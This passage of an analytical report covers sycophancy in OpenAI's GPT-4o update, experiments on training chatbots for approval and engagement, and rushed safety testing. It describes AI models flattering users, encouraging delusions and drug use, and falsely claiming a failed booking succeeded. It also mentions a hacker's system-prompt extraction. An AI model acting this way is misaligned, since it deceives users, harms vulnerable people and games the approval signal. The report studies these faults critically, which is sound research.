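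The system prompt may have contributed to the problem as well as the fix. Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects on its behaviour. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its instructions, according to Fortune (2025). Willison believed that OpenAI had removed a line telling ChatGPT to match the user's vibe, but he noted that the company had not confirmed this. In its longer explanation, OpenAI mentioned the prompt only as a remedy and blamed training, though the reward signals would be less responsible if a badly worded instruction caused much of the problem.

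### How a new signal can tip the balance

OpenAI had combined several changes in HH, hoping to make better use of user feedback, more recent data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not said what the primary signal measures.

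As with the business plan in the earlier example, the result depends on how heavily approval counts. A second illustration, also with invented numbers, shows where the balance tips. Suppose that an honest answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of *w* and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − *w*, the total scores are:

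- honest answer: 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.7 − 0.2*w*
- flattering answer: 0.4(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.4 + 0.5*w*

The flattering answer wins when 0.4 + 0.5*w* is greater than 0.7 − 0.2*w*, which happens once *w* passes 3/7, or about 0.43.

| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

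Engineers can cross that threshold without changing the primary signal. Suppose the primary signal counts for 6 points and approval for 4. Approval then has a weight of 0.40, and the honest answer scores slightly higher than the flattering one. If engineers add a thumbs-up signal worth 1 point, approval has 5 of 11 points, a weight of about 0.45, and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.63 to 0.61.

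Testing each change separately can also miss the problem. Suppose approval starts with a weight of 0.35. Raising the weight alone to 0.40 leaves the honest answer ahead, by 0.62 to 0.60. Suppose also that memory lets the model tailor its praise to the user, which raises the flattering answer's approval score from 0.9 to 1. At the original weight, the honest answer still wins, by 0.63 to 0.61. But with both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.64 to 0.62. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it has no evidence of a broad effect.

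Real training is more complicated because it covers a vast number of prompts and shifts the model gradually. OpenAI has published neither its weights nor its method of combining the scores, and its account of the mechanism was an early assessment written within a week of the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave a simpler account, in which the teams examined what had gone into HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Joanne Jang, who led the Model Behavior team, said that OpenAI had not built in enough nuance when it incorporated user feedback.

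It is also unclear how new this use of feedback was. OpenAI's first explanation said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, but three days later it called the signal an addition in this update. This surprised Willison, since the company had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. OpenAI had also trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices between millions of pairs of slightly different answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. The new signal therefore probably strengthened the influence user preferences already had on training.

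OpenAI first blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback. People usually rate an answer soon after reading it, before they have acted on any advice in it. Someone whom ChatGPT encourages to quit a job may click thumbs-up that evening and regret quitting a month later. The company said it would start weighing long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help with bad advice whose results become obvious, but less with users who have grown dependent on the chatbot, because they may remain satisfied for months. It would not help if OpenAI measured long-term satisfaction by whether people came back, since HH did well on that measure.

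### What the checks could and could not find

HH passed nearly every check that OpenAI ran. Its results on the offline tests, which use prepared questions, generally looked good, including on the tests of behaviour. Its safety scores were among the best of the candidates, and users in the A/B test liked it.

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. Training had rewarded the updated model partly for answers that earned a thumbs-up, and the A/B test measured, among other things, how often users gave its answers a thumbs-up. If people rate flattery higher than it deserves, that error affects both the training and the test, so a good test result adds little assurance. The test was useful for finding out whether the update had made ChatGPT slow, confusing or unpleasant, but detecting flattery would have required comparing the answers with a standard other than users' reactions.

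OpenAI had such a standard in its Model Spec, which required the model not to be sycophantic and to act like a firm sounding board when users asked for criticism of their ideas. But no test in the launch process measured whether a new model met this standard. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects a user's manner and feelings back at them, but had not made either line of research part of the launch process.

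The technology of the time allowed for a suitable test. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Georgetown Law pointed to two sets of sycophancy questions that anyone could download. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune the day before the rollback that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted. A few days later he wrote that OpenAI should certainly have had tests for sycophancy, but in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* he also asked what they would have shown. A score is useful only if someone has decided how much flattery is too much and is willing to delay a popular model that exceeds the limit.

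The missing test supports the view that the release was a mistake, since OpenAI could not have deliberately ignored a result it did not have. But the multitask model would also lead one to expect this omission. OpenAI carefully measured approval and usage and did not measure the harm that might come with them.

### How definite the warning was

Hands-on testing by people was the only check that raised doubts about the update. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some expert testers were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style. The company considered holding back the update because of the testers' impressions but launched it anyway, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

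Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific objection. A member of the Model Behavior team said the team thought HH felt off. The reporters write that it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy. The article places this before the launch, and if that is right, someone had already correctly identified the fault as sycophancy.

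Both accounts may be accurate, since a tester can complain in a chat channel without recording a formal objection. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The company may also have treated the objection as a matter of taste because it came from Model Behavior, the team in charge of tone. That team apparently could not block the launch, although reviewers could have done so if they had found that the model helped people make weapons. At the time, OpenAI did not formally treat personality as a safety matter.

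The accounts agree on most of the other important points. Users in the trial preferred HH, experts had reservations, OpenAI had no specific test for the fault, and it gave more weight to the positive figures. Only Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that HH did better on daily return, though this is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it examines "usage patterns" in A/B tests. They are also the only source for the Slack channel. Both claims rest on several unnamed employees, so this report grades them as "reported", while it grades the decision to launch despite the testers' doubts as "admitted".

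The Decoder's later summary went further, saying that management had overridden the team's concerns because engagement metrics took priority. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote only that performance metrics had "won out over vibes", without naming anyone who made the choice. Turley was overseeing the update, but that does not prove he heard or rejected the objection.

OpenAI had also seen more general warnings. In 2020, some employees worried about Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to offer artificial friends, because many users had fallen in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Others in the company argued that adults should be free to use such a service. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

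A later study was more directly relevant to using return rates as a yardstick. In autumn 2024, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, because lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. But the finding was a good reason not to assume that people who return every day are being well served.

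### The version OpenAI restored

After the rollback, OpenAI told users that they were using an earlier version with more balanced behaviour. The company had released this version, which staff called GG, on 27 March. GG was probably less sycophantic than HH, but Altman had criticised it too, writing on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying".

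OpenAI could have gone back to a version from before March. It chose GG to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Those improvements were useful to customers and mattered in the competition with Google. When GG came out, it ranked second on LM Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, behind only Google's Gemini 2.5 (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*). Nobody has reported that the ranking influenced OpenAI's choice. Still, Altman's remark suggests that the company knowingly accepted some sycophancy in exchange for a more capable model.

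This second decision has had less attention than the first, perhaps because GG provoked no comparable protest. HH's flattery was so crude that many users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the model within days, which supports the argument that companies correct their mistakes. GG pleased users in less obvious ways, and it again became the default model for hundreds of millions of people.

Signs of trouble appeared before HH. In March, Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked several deputies to look into the emails. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said they had alerted the company to behaviour it had not seen before. GG was released four days before the end of that month, so some of these conversations probably involved an older version.

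OpenAI's investigators also searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Altman's argument for learning from early releases depends on the company noticing when something goes wrong. In this case it noticed what people complained about, and someone who believes that a chatbot has revealed the secrets of the universe is unlikely to complain.

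### What the count of crises can show

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. An accountant in New York came to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he was living in a simulated reality. ChatGPT told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

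These cases show that the model could encourage delusions in long conversations, but not how often it did. Among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, many would have a breakdown with or without a chatbot, and someone in the early stages of a delusion may spend more time talking to a chatbot. But reporters can find only the cases that somebody reveals to them, so the true number could be far higher than 50.

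The count also doesn't separate one version from another. HH was available to everyone for only a few days, while many harmful conversations lasted for weeks or months. Adam Raine, for example, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before HH was released to the public. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots and says most involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the model most ChatGPT users had, so it would probably account for most cases even if it were no worse than its rivals. A proper comparison would require the number of crises for each version and the number of hours people spent using it.

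### The changes OpenAI promised

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality problems, as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this based on expert judgement or indirect measurements, even when the A/B tests looked good. This promise matters most because it reverses the rule by which HH was approved. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, improve its offline tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a new model before release.

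Those volunteers might have caught HH, since OpenAI's most vocal users disliked it immediately, but they might also have liked it, as the people in the A/B test did. The sycophancy test would be more reliable than the volunteers, provided it included long conversations as well as single questions. OpenAI did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up ratings or tracking how many users returned. It had good reasons to keep both, because a thumbs-down often identifies a real error, but the temptation therefore remained, and the company was relying on its new checks to resist it.

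Outsiders cannot see whether OpenAI has blocked any launches since then, but they can more easily check a smaller promise. OpenAI said it would explain the known limitations of incremental ChatGPT updates when it announced them. Its June 2025 release notes listed limitations of a new voice feature, including occasional drops in sound quality and unintended sounds resembling advertisements or music. But between January and May 2026, OpenAI used the notes to announce several updates to the tone and style of its default models without listing any known faults in the models' behavior. Those were the updates most similar to HH. OpenAI may have described their limitations elsewhere.

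### Whether the motive was commercial

The answer to the first of the four questions is plainly yes. OpenAI needed to attract investors and paying customers, it was competing with Google, and the people who ran ChatGPT tracked how many users returned.

The second question also has a fairly good answer. OpenAI considered withholding HH and decided to launch it, so this case has a date and a rejected alternative, but still no named decision-maker. Restoring GG was a separate decision with its own alternative, though the evidence for OpenAI's reason comes only from reporting.

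OpenAI says that HH was noticeably more sycophantic than its predecessor, and the company had no reason to exaggerate that. But it has published no figures, and independent researchers had little chance to produce their own because, according to Neowin (2025), HH was at first available only in ChatGPT and not through the interface developers use to run large numbers of queries.

The fourth question, whether OpenAI would have decided otherwise without commercial pressure, remains open. If Hill and Valentino-DeVries are right about daily return, a measure with obvious commercial value counted in HH's favour. But users also preferred HH's answers, which might have persuaded a non-commercial developer too. No one has reported a deadline or a rival's launch that forced OpenAI to release HH that day, and another week of testing would probably have cost the company little. This makes it more likely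 that the people in charge did not think the doubts were serious, and less likely that they knowingly accepted a serious danger for money. Commercial pressure could still have contributed by making good usage figures seem more convincing than a colleague's doubts.

The lawsuits allege that OpenAI made GPT-4o sycophantic on purpose. In June 2026, the mother of Alice Carrier, who had talked to GPT-4o about suicide in the days before she killed herself, sued the company. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law, 2026) alleges that OpenAI designed the model specifically to hold sycophantic conversations that would keep users hooked. The record of the April update supports only the weaker claim that OpenAI rewarded approval and then preferred a version that people liked and used more. Altman publicly called the resulting flattery annoying and the company removed HH within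 days, neither of which suggests that OpenAI had wanted flattery that obvious.

Internal records could probably settle much of this. The most useful would be the document or messages in which someone approved HH, and the list of results that person saw. The commercial explanation would be much stronger if the case for launch relied on a forecast of more daily users, but the motive would still be mixed if the only reason given was that people found the answers more helpful. The dates and contents of the Slack channel would show whether Model Behavior warned of a danger to users or merely disliked the tone, and whether the person who approved the launch had read the warning. Engineers' notes on the thumbs-up signal would show what they hoped to improve by adding it. Records of the discussions on 27 and 28 April would show whether anyone proposed going back further than GG, and why the others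 disagreed.

Some of these records may reach investigators. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on how it keeps users engaged and on its models' tendency towards sycophancy, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" and already had measures in place to protect its users (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

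## Experiments on training models for approval, sales and engagement

OpenAI changed several things at once in its April 2025 update, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up signal. An experiment can isolate the effect of a reward by comparing copies of one model that differ only in that reward. A few teams have run experiments close to this, and most found that rewarding approval made a model worse in some way. But some effects were small, and several tests used simulated customers.

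### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Meta ran the test that most resembles OpenAI's update. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can react to an answer with a heart, called a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, a second AI model that scores answers, to predict which ones would get a heart. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. But people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week, which is one reason the researchers chose this signal.

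The team then trained three copies of one of Meta's Llama models. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every copy, and varied only the weight on hearts. Each copy answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The helpfulness scores come from separate offline tests.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
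|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the two versions trained on hearts, probably because the reward model sometimes marked down valid refusals. Han and colleagues had noticed this problem, which arose because people rarely put a heart on a refusal, even a justified one. Filtering such examples out of the reward model's training data helped only slightly, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Users also often give a heart as a friendly conversation ends, which explains why the version with the highest weight on hearts began saying goodbye to people who were not leaving.

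This is good evidence, because the team changed one weight at a time and Meta had little to gain from publishing lower safety scores. However, adding any third goal would have diluted the other two. With hearts at 0.3, safety's share of the total weight drops from 30% to 23%. Dilution would explain why helpfulness fell even though hearts and helpfulness generally went together. Oddly, tripling the weight on hearts also did not clearly make safety worse. A fourth copy with a harmless extra reward, such as one for correct spelling, would have shown how much of the loss was due to approval. A lower score in an offline test also does not show that any user received dangerous advice.

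### When a few users reward bad advice

The people most at risk from a flattering chatbot may be too few to affect an average across all users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small Llama model that already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other AI models playing the users.

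In one task the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when told about it. After training, the chatbot would claim the booking had gone through, or try to talk the user out of the trip. In another task, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, so it learned to do that.

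Most real people would not reward such advice, so the team made most of the simulated users sensible and only a few gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with the rest.

To see why, suppose that 20 of 1,000 users give a thumbs-up only for encouragement, and the other 980 only for sound advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 980 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. One that can tell the two groups apart and answers each accordingly gets all 1,000. It only needs some clue about which group a user is in. The chatbot in this experiment got such clues from background details about each user, and a commercial chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have similar ones.

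Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity missed the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy before each launch would therefore offer little protection against this fault unless the tests included susceptible users.

Williams and colleagues designed the susceptible users to reward harmful answers. Their experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are or how often they rate answers. It involved no real people, partly because a realistic version would be expensive and ethically difficult.

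### Selling products, candidates and posts

Businesses also train models to write advertisements and other persuasive text. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to succeed in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source. For each item, a model wrote two versions, 20 simulated people chose between them, and training made the model more likely to write like the winning version. After training, another AI model checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for false or harmful content.

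The results below come from a training method that also taught the model to predict the audience's comments. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests against the untrained one.

| Market | Model | Gain in win rate | Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
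| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's best-known figures are harder to interpret. Its summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those numbers come from two differently trained versions of Llama. The election figures likewise pair a gain by Llama with a rise in disinformation by Qwen.

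The relative increases can also mislead. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation means that about three more pitches in every thousand contained it. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose more, from about 17 posts in a thousand to 48, while Llama's fell. "Disinformation" here means any figure that the source did not contain, so a post that changed "at least 78" deaths to 80 counted. Both models also encouraged unsafe acts more often on social media and used more populist language in the elections, though populist language isn't necessarily false or dangerous.

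El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by facts such as age and income, instead of a short biography. Misrepresentation and populist language again rose on average, but disinformation in the elections did not change overall, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Another weakness is that the trained models were compared with untrained ones, and not with a copy trained on randomly chosen messages, which would have shown whether any extra training makes a model less careful with facts. The experiment does show that an instruction to be truthful is not enough to prevent such a change, since the models had that instruction throughout.

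### How a slight preference grows

These simulations depend on people rewarding the wrong answers, and the problem looks milder in real ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of people's choices between two answers, including votes from LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for validation was often strongest where the user deserved it. This suggests that people don't simply want flattery, which gives some support to the view that sycophancy is a correctable mistake.

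However, even a slight preference can have a large effect after enough training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training on people's ratings. In the idealised version, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(*βr*), or 2.718 to the power *β* × *r*, where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the training. The results are then rescaled to add up to 1. According to a summary of this kind of analysis in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the initial effect depends on whether answers that endorse the user's view have a higher average reward than the others.

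Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users half the time, and that agreeing has a reward of 0.6 while correcting them has a reward of 0.5. After training, the odds of agreement are exp(0.1*β*) to 1, so the model agrees 73% of the time when *β* is 10 and 88% of the time when *β* is 20. The analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so a real model may change less, but it explains how raters with mild preferences could produce an obviously sycophantic model that they didn't want.

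### What flattery does to users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 2,405 people. The experiments tested whether people enjoy a chatbot's flattery but then ignore it, in which case it might be harmless. A 2025 preprint of the same name reported two of them, and the journal version added a third, with similar results.

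In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a quarrel they had had and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version that endorsed what they had done or one that did not. People who got the endorsing version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers about 9% higher, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to use it again.

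The effects on judgement were larger in the other two experiments, in which participants imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed for a quarrel. Willingness to repair the relationship fell by 28% in one and 21% in the other. In one of these experiments, some participants were told that a person had written the advice and others that an AI had. People trusted the advice less when they were told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much, so a warning label would probably not help much.

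Klein and Leffler's argument that reputation protects quality depends on customers leaving when they get a bad product. In these experiments, people whose judgement had suffered were more inclined to come back. That is the best experimental support for the claim that the market rewards sycophancy, but the experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, because participants often read neutral answers as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. Some of those who discussed their own quarrels may also have been in the right. The willingness to apologise was only an intention, and many people who mean to apologise never do.

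Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They argue that developers have little incentive to change this. The experiments do not test that claim, because they included no model from a non-commercial developer for comparison.

### Heavier use and worse outcomes

A company that trains models for engagement wants people to return often or stay longer, so it matters whether heavy use is itself harmful. In the four-week trial of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), heavier use was associated with worse outcomes. According to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, and the researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic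 use.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, but the participants decided how long to talk. In *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, OpenAI and MIT Media Lab therefore warned that the correlation between daily use and worse outcomes did not establish a cause.

A participant whose relationship ends in the second week might talk to ChatGPT more because she is lonely, and she would have been lonelier at the end of the month even if she had never used it. Adjusting for her loneliness on the first day would not account for this, because the breakup came later. Even if ChatGPT comforted her, she would appear in the results as a heavy user who got worse. It is equally possible that long conversations with the chatbot made her lonelier by taking up evenings she would have spent with friends. To distinguish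 these explanations, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use, perhaps by giving some people a daily limit.

In one of the randomised comparisons, the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. This is weak evidence against the idea that a more appealing chatbot is automatically more harmful, because the comparison tested a pleasant voice rather than flattery, and four weeks is a short time in which to become dependent.

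OpenAI's companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), could not show cause and effect either. It combined the survey of ChatGPT users with an automated search of over 3 million conversations for emotional cues. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of those cues. If the harm is concentrated in the same way, a comparison of averages could easily miss it.

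### Simulated customers and counterweights

Defenders of the companies could object that simulated customers, unlike real ones, cannot check facts, return a disappointing product or warn other people. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented facts, which would reduce the harm. They also tried the sales pitches on 38 people, who chose the trained Llama's version over the original in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. The simulated customers gave a very similar result, so they predicted people's tastes well. But nobody in the study bought anything, so it cannot show whether misled customers would have come back. El and Zou also did not test whether people preferred the false pitches in particular.

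Companies already train chatbots for engagement with real users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, which runs a chatbot platform, used a reward model to reject the less engaging of several possible answers. This lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised user retention by more than 30%. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed with the stated goal of increasing engagement. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement in week-long trials. However, each version differed from the previous one in many ways, so these trials cannot isolate how training for engagement affects safety.

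The better objection is that no sensible company trains for approval alone. Meta's chat characters, for example, had to pass automated safety checks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, before each release. A developer can also add a penalty for agreement to the reward. In the example with mistaken users, subtracting 0.1 from the reward for every agreeing answer would bring agreement back to 50%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* treats such a penalty as fairly simple if the developer can reliably detect agreement. It is harder to keep the other benefits of training on people's preferences. A penalty on all agreement would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

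Williams and colleagues tried two fixes, with mixed results. They first added ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data in some runs. This did little to stop the chatbot from encouraging harmful behaviour but improved its scores on standard safety tests, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. They then used another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which often worked better. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped claiming false successes but learned to steer users away from booking at all, which the filter was worse at catching.

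Counterweights can clearly reduce some harms, but they work only on faults that somebody has thought to look for. The same problem arises in Holmström and Milgrom's model, where effort moves away from whatever the employer does not measure. However, the models in these experiments were far smaller and less capable than those companies now sell, and a better model might also be a better judge of what to filter out.

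### What a field experiment would need to measure

A convincing experiment would resemble Meta's test of hearts, but with more versions and a much longer follow-up. A company could train four copies of one model: one with no reward for approval, one with a reward for approval, one with that reward and a penalty for sycophancy, and one with an unrelated reward of the same weight. It would then randomly assign each user to one version for several months.

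Ratings, return visits and revenue would show how much the company gained. Harm would have to be measured independently of user satisfaction. Researchers could count how often each version endorsed a false belief or a dangerous plan in the same set of long test conversations. Clinicians who did not know which version they were reading could assess a sample of real conversations. Researchers could also survey users about loneliness, money and regretted decisions weeks after the advice. They would need to say in advance which groups they considered vulnerable, because in a large trial someone can always find a group that did badly by chance.

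The trial would have to be enormous to detect rare harms. Suppose one user in 10,000 would normally have a serious crisis during the trial, and rewarding approval doubles that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group. Among 981 people, they would probably see no cases. Few universities could recruit so many people, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could.

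An ethics board might object to giving people a version that researchers suspect is harmful. It would probably want to exclude anyone in distress, though the trial may most need to study those people. OpenAI could start with any data it has kept from its A/B test of HH. The groups were small and the test was probably too short to reveal rare crises, but comparing the groups' conversations could still show how much more often HH endorsed mistaken beliefs or bad plans.

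## Safety testing shortened to meet launch dates

A company under commercial pressure may also spend less time testing a model before release. Whether that leaves users worse off depends largely on what more testing would have found. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, whose testers reportedly had six months to test GPT-4 but only one week to test GPT-4o.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush their tests, citing three anonymous people familiar with the matter. OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date, and the testers fitted their evaluations into a single week despite employees' complaints. These were the Preparedness Framework's tests for catastrophic risks, and GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply them.

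OpenAI invited employees to a launch party for GPT-4o before safety tests had started. One person complained that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The invitation doesn't prove that OpenAI would have ignored a failed test, since it could have cancelled the party, and many of the dismayed employees had themselves expected GPT-4o to pass. They were upset because OpenAI seemed to treat its new safety procedure as an afterthought.

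A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team largely defended the process. He told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. The work had begun before that week, with his team rehearsing the tests and booking human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But he had also had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have little time to analyse them.

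In April, he and several leaders, including Mira Murati, had agreed that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution, because a bad result would not have forced the company to choose between safety and its launch date. But it protected users only from dangers the team could find in a week, and it suggests the leaders were more willing to change the model than the date.

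OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that this delayed the new voice feature until the autumn, which disappointed users who had expected it at once. When OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card that August, it rated the model low in three of the framework's four risk categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. Those ratings fit the representative's view that the tests were adequate, but they come from the company whose haste is in question.

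The Florida Attorney General alleges in a complaint that OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google planned to release a new model that spring, and moved GPT-4o's launch forward to the day before. The dates are consistent with this, since GPT-4o launched on 13 May and Google's annual developers' conference opened on 14 May. But Google had announced the conference in March, so OpenAI could have chosen 13 May to overshadow it without moving the launch forward.

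The state also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who demanded more time. That would identify a decision-maker, which the April 2025 update does not do. However, the state's lawyers cite no source for either allegation, or for their claim that GPT-4o required months of testing. They quote the remark about the party from the Post's article next to these claims, but the article does not describe Altman refusing staff more time. The two accounts therefore support each other less than they seem to.

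The Decoder suggested another possible motive, that OpenAI's management thought the dangers of current AI were exaggerated. Someone who is sure a model is harmless will see little point in a second week of tests, with or without a rival. But that would explain only why the leaders accepted a short test, not why they insisted on a date in May.

### Days instead of months

After GPT-4o, OpenAI committed to allowing more time for testing. "Let's not do it again," the preparedness representative recalled his colleagues saying. OpenAI may not have kept this commitment for long. Eleven months after the launch, the Financial Times article *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate OpenAI's models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported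 that some evaluators had less than a week.

According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, one person who knew about the testing of GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the tests. This is the most direct evidence that the length of testing matters, because a one-week test of the same model by the same methods would probably have missed those abilities.

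Some sources also spoke directly about the motive. A person involved in testing OpenAI's o3 before its release said "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster" and called this reckless. Other sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. These people were closer to the decisions than outside critics, although a tester may be guessing why a manager chose a date.

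The comparison with GPT-4 is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which spent part of those six months improving the model. Lauren Kahn, who examined GPT-4 for its military uses, was surprised by how detailed its help with a cyberattack was. She and other security testers then found that its answers became considerably safer during the testing, as the Financial Times (2023) reported. By 2025, OpenAI also had tests from earlier models, and it had announced o3 in December 2024 and invited safety researchers to apply for early access. But o3 was much more capable than GPT-4, so testers had more to look for.

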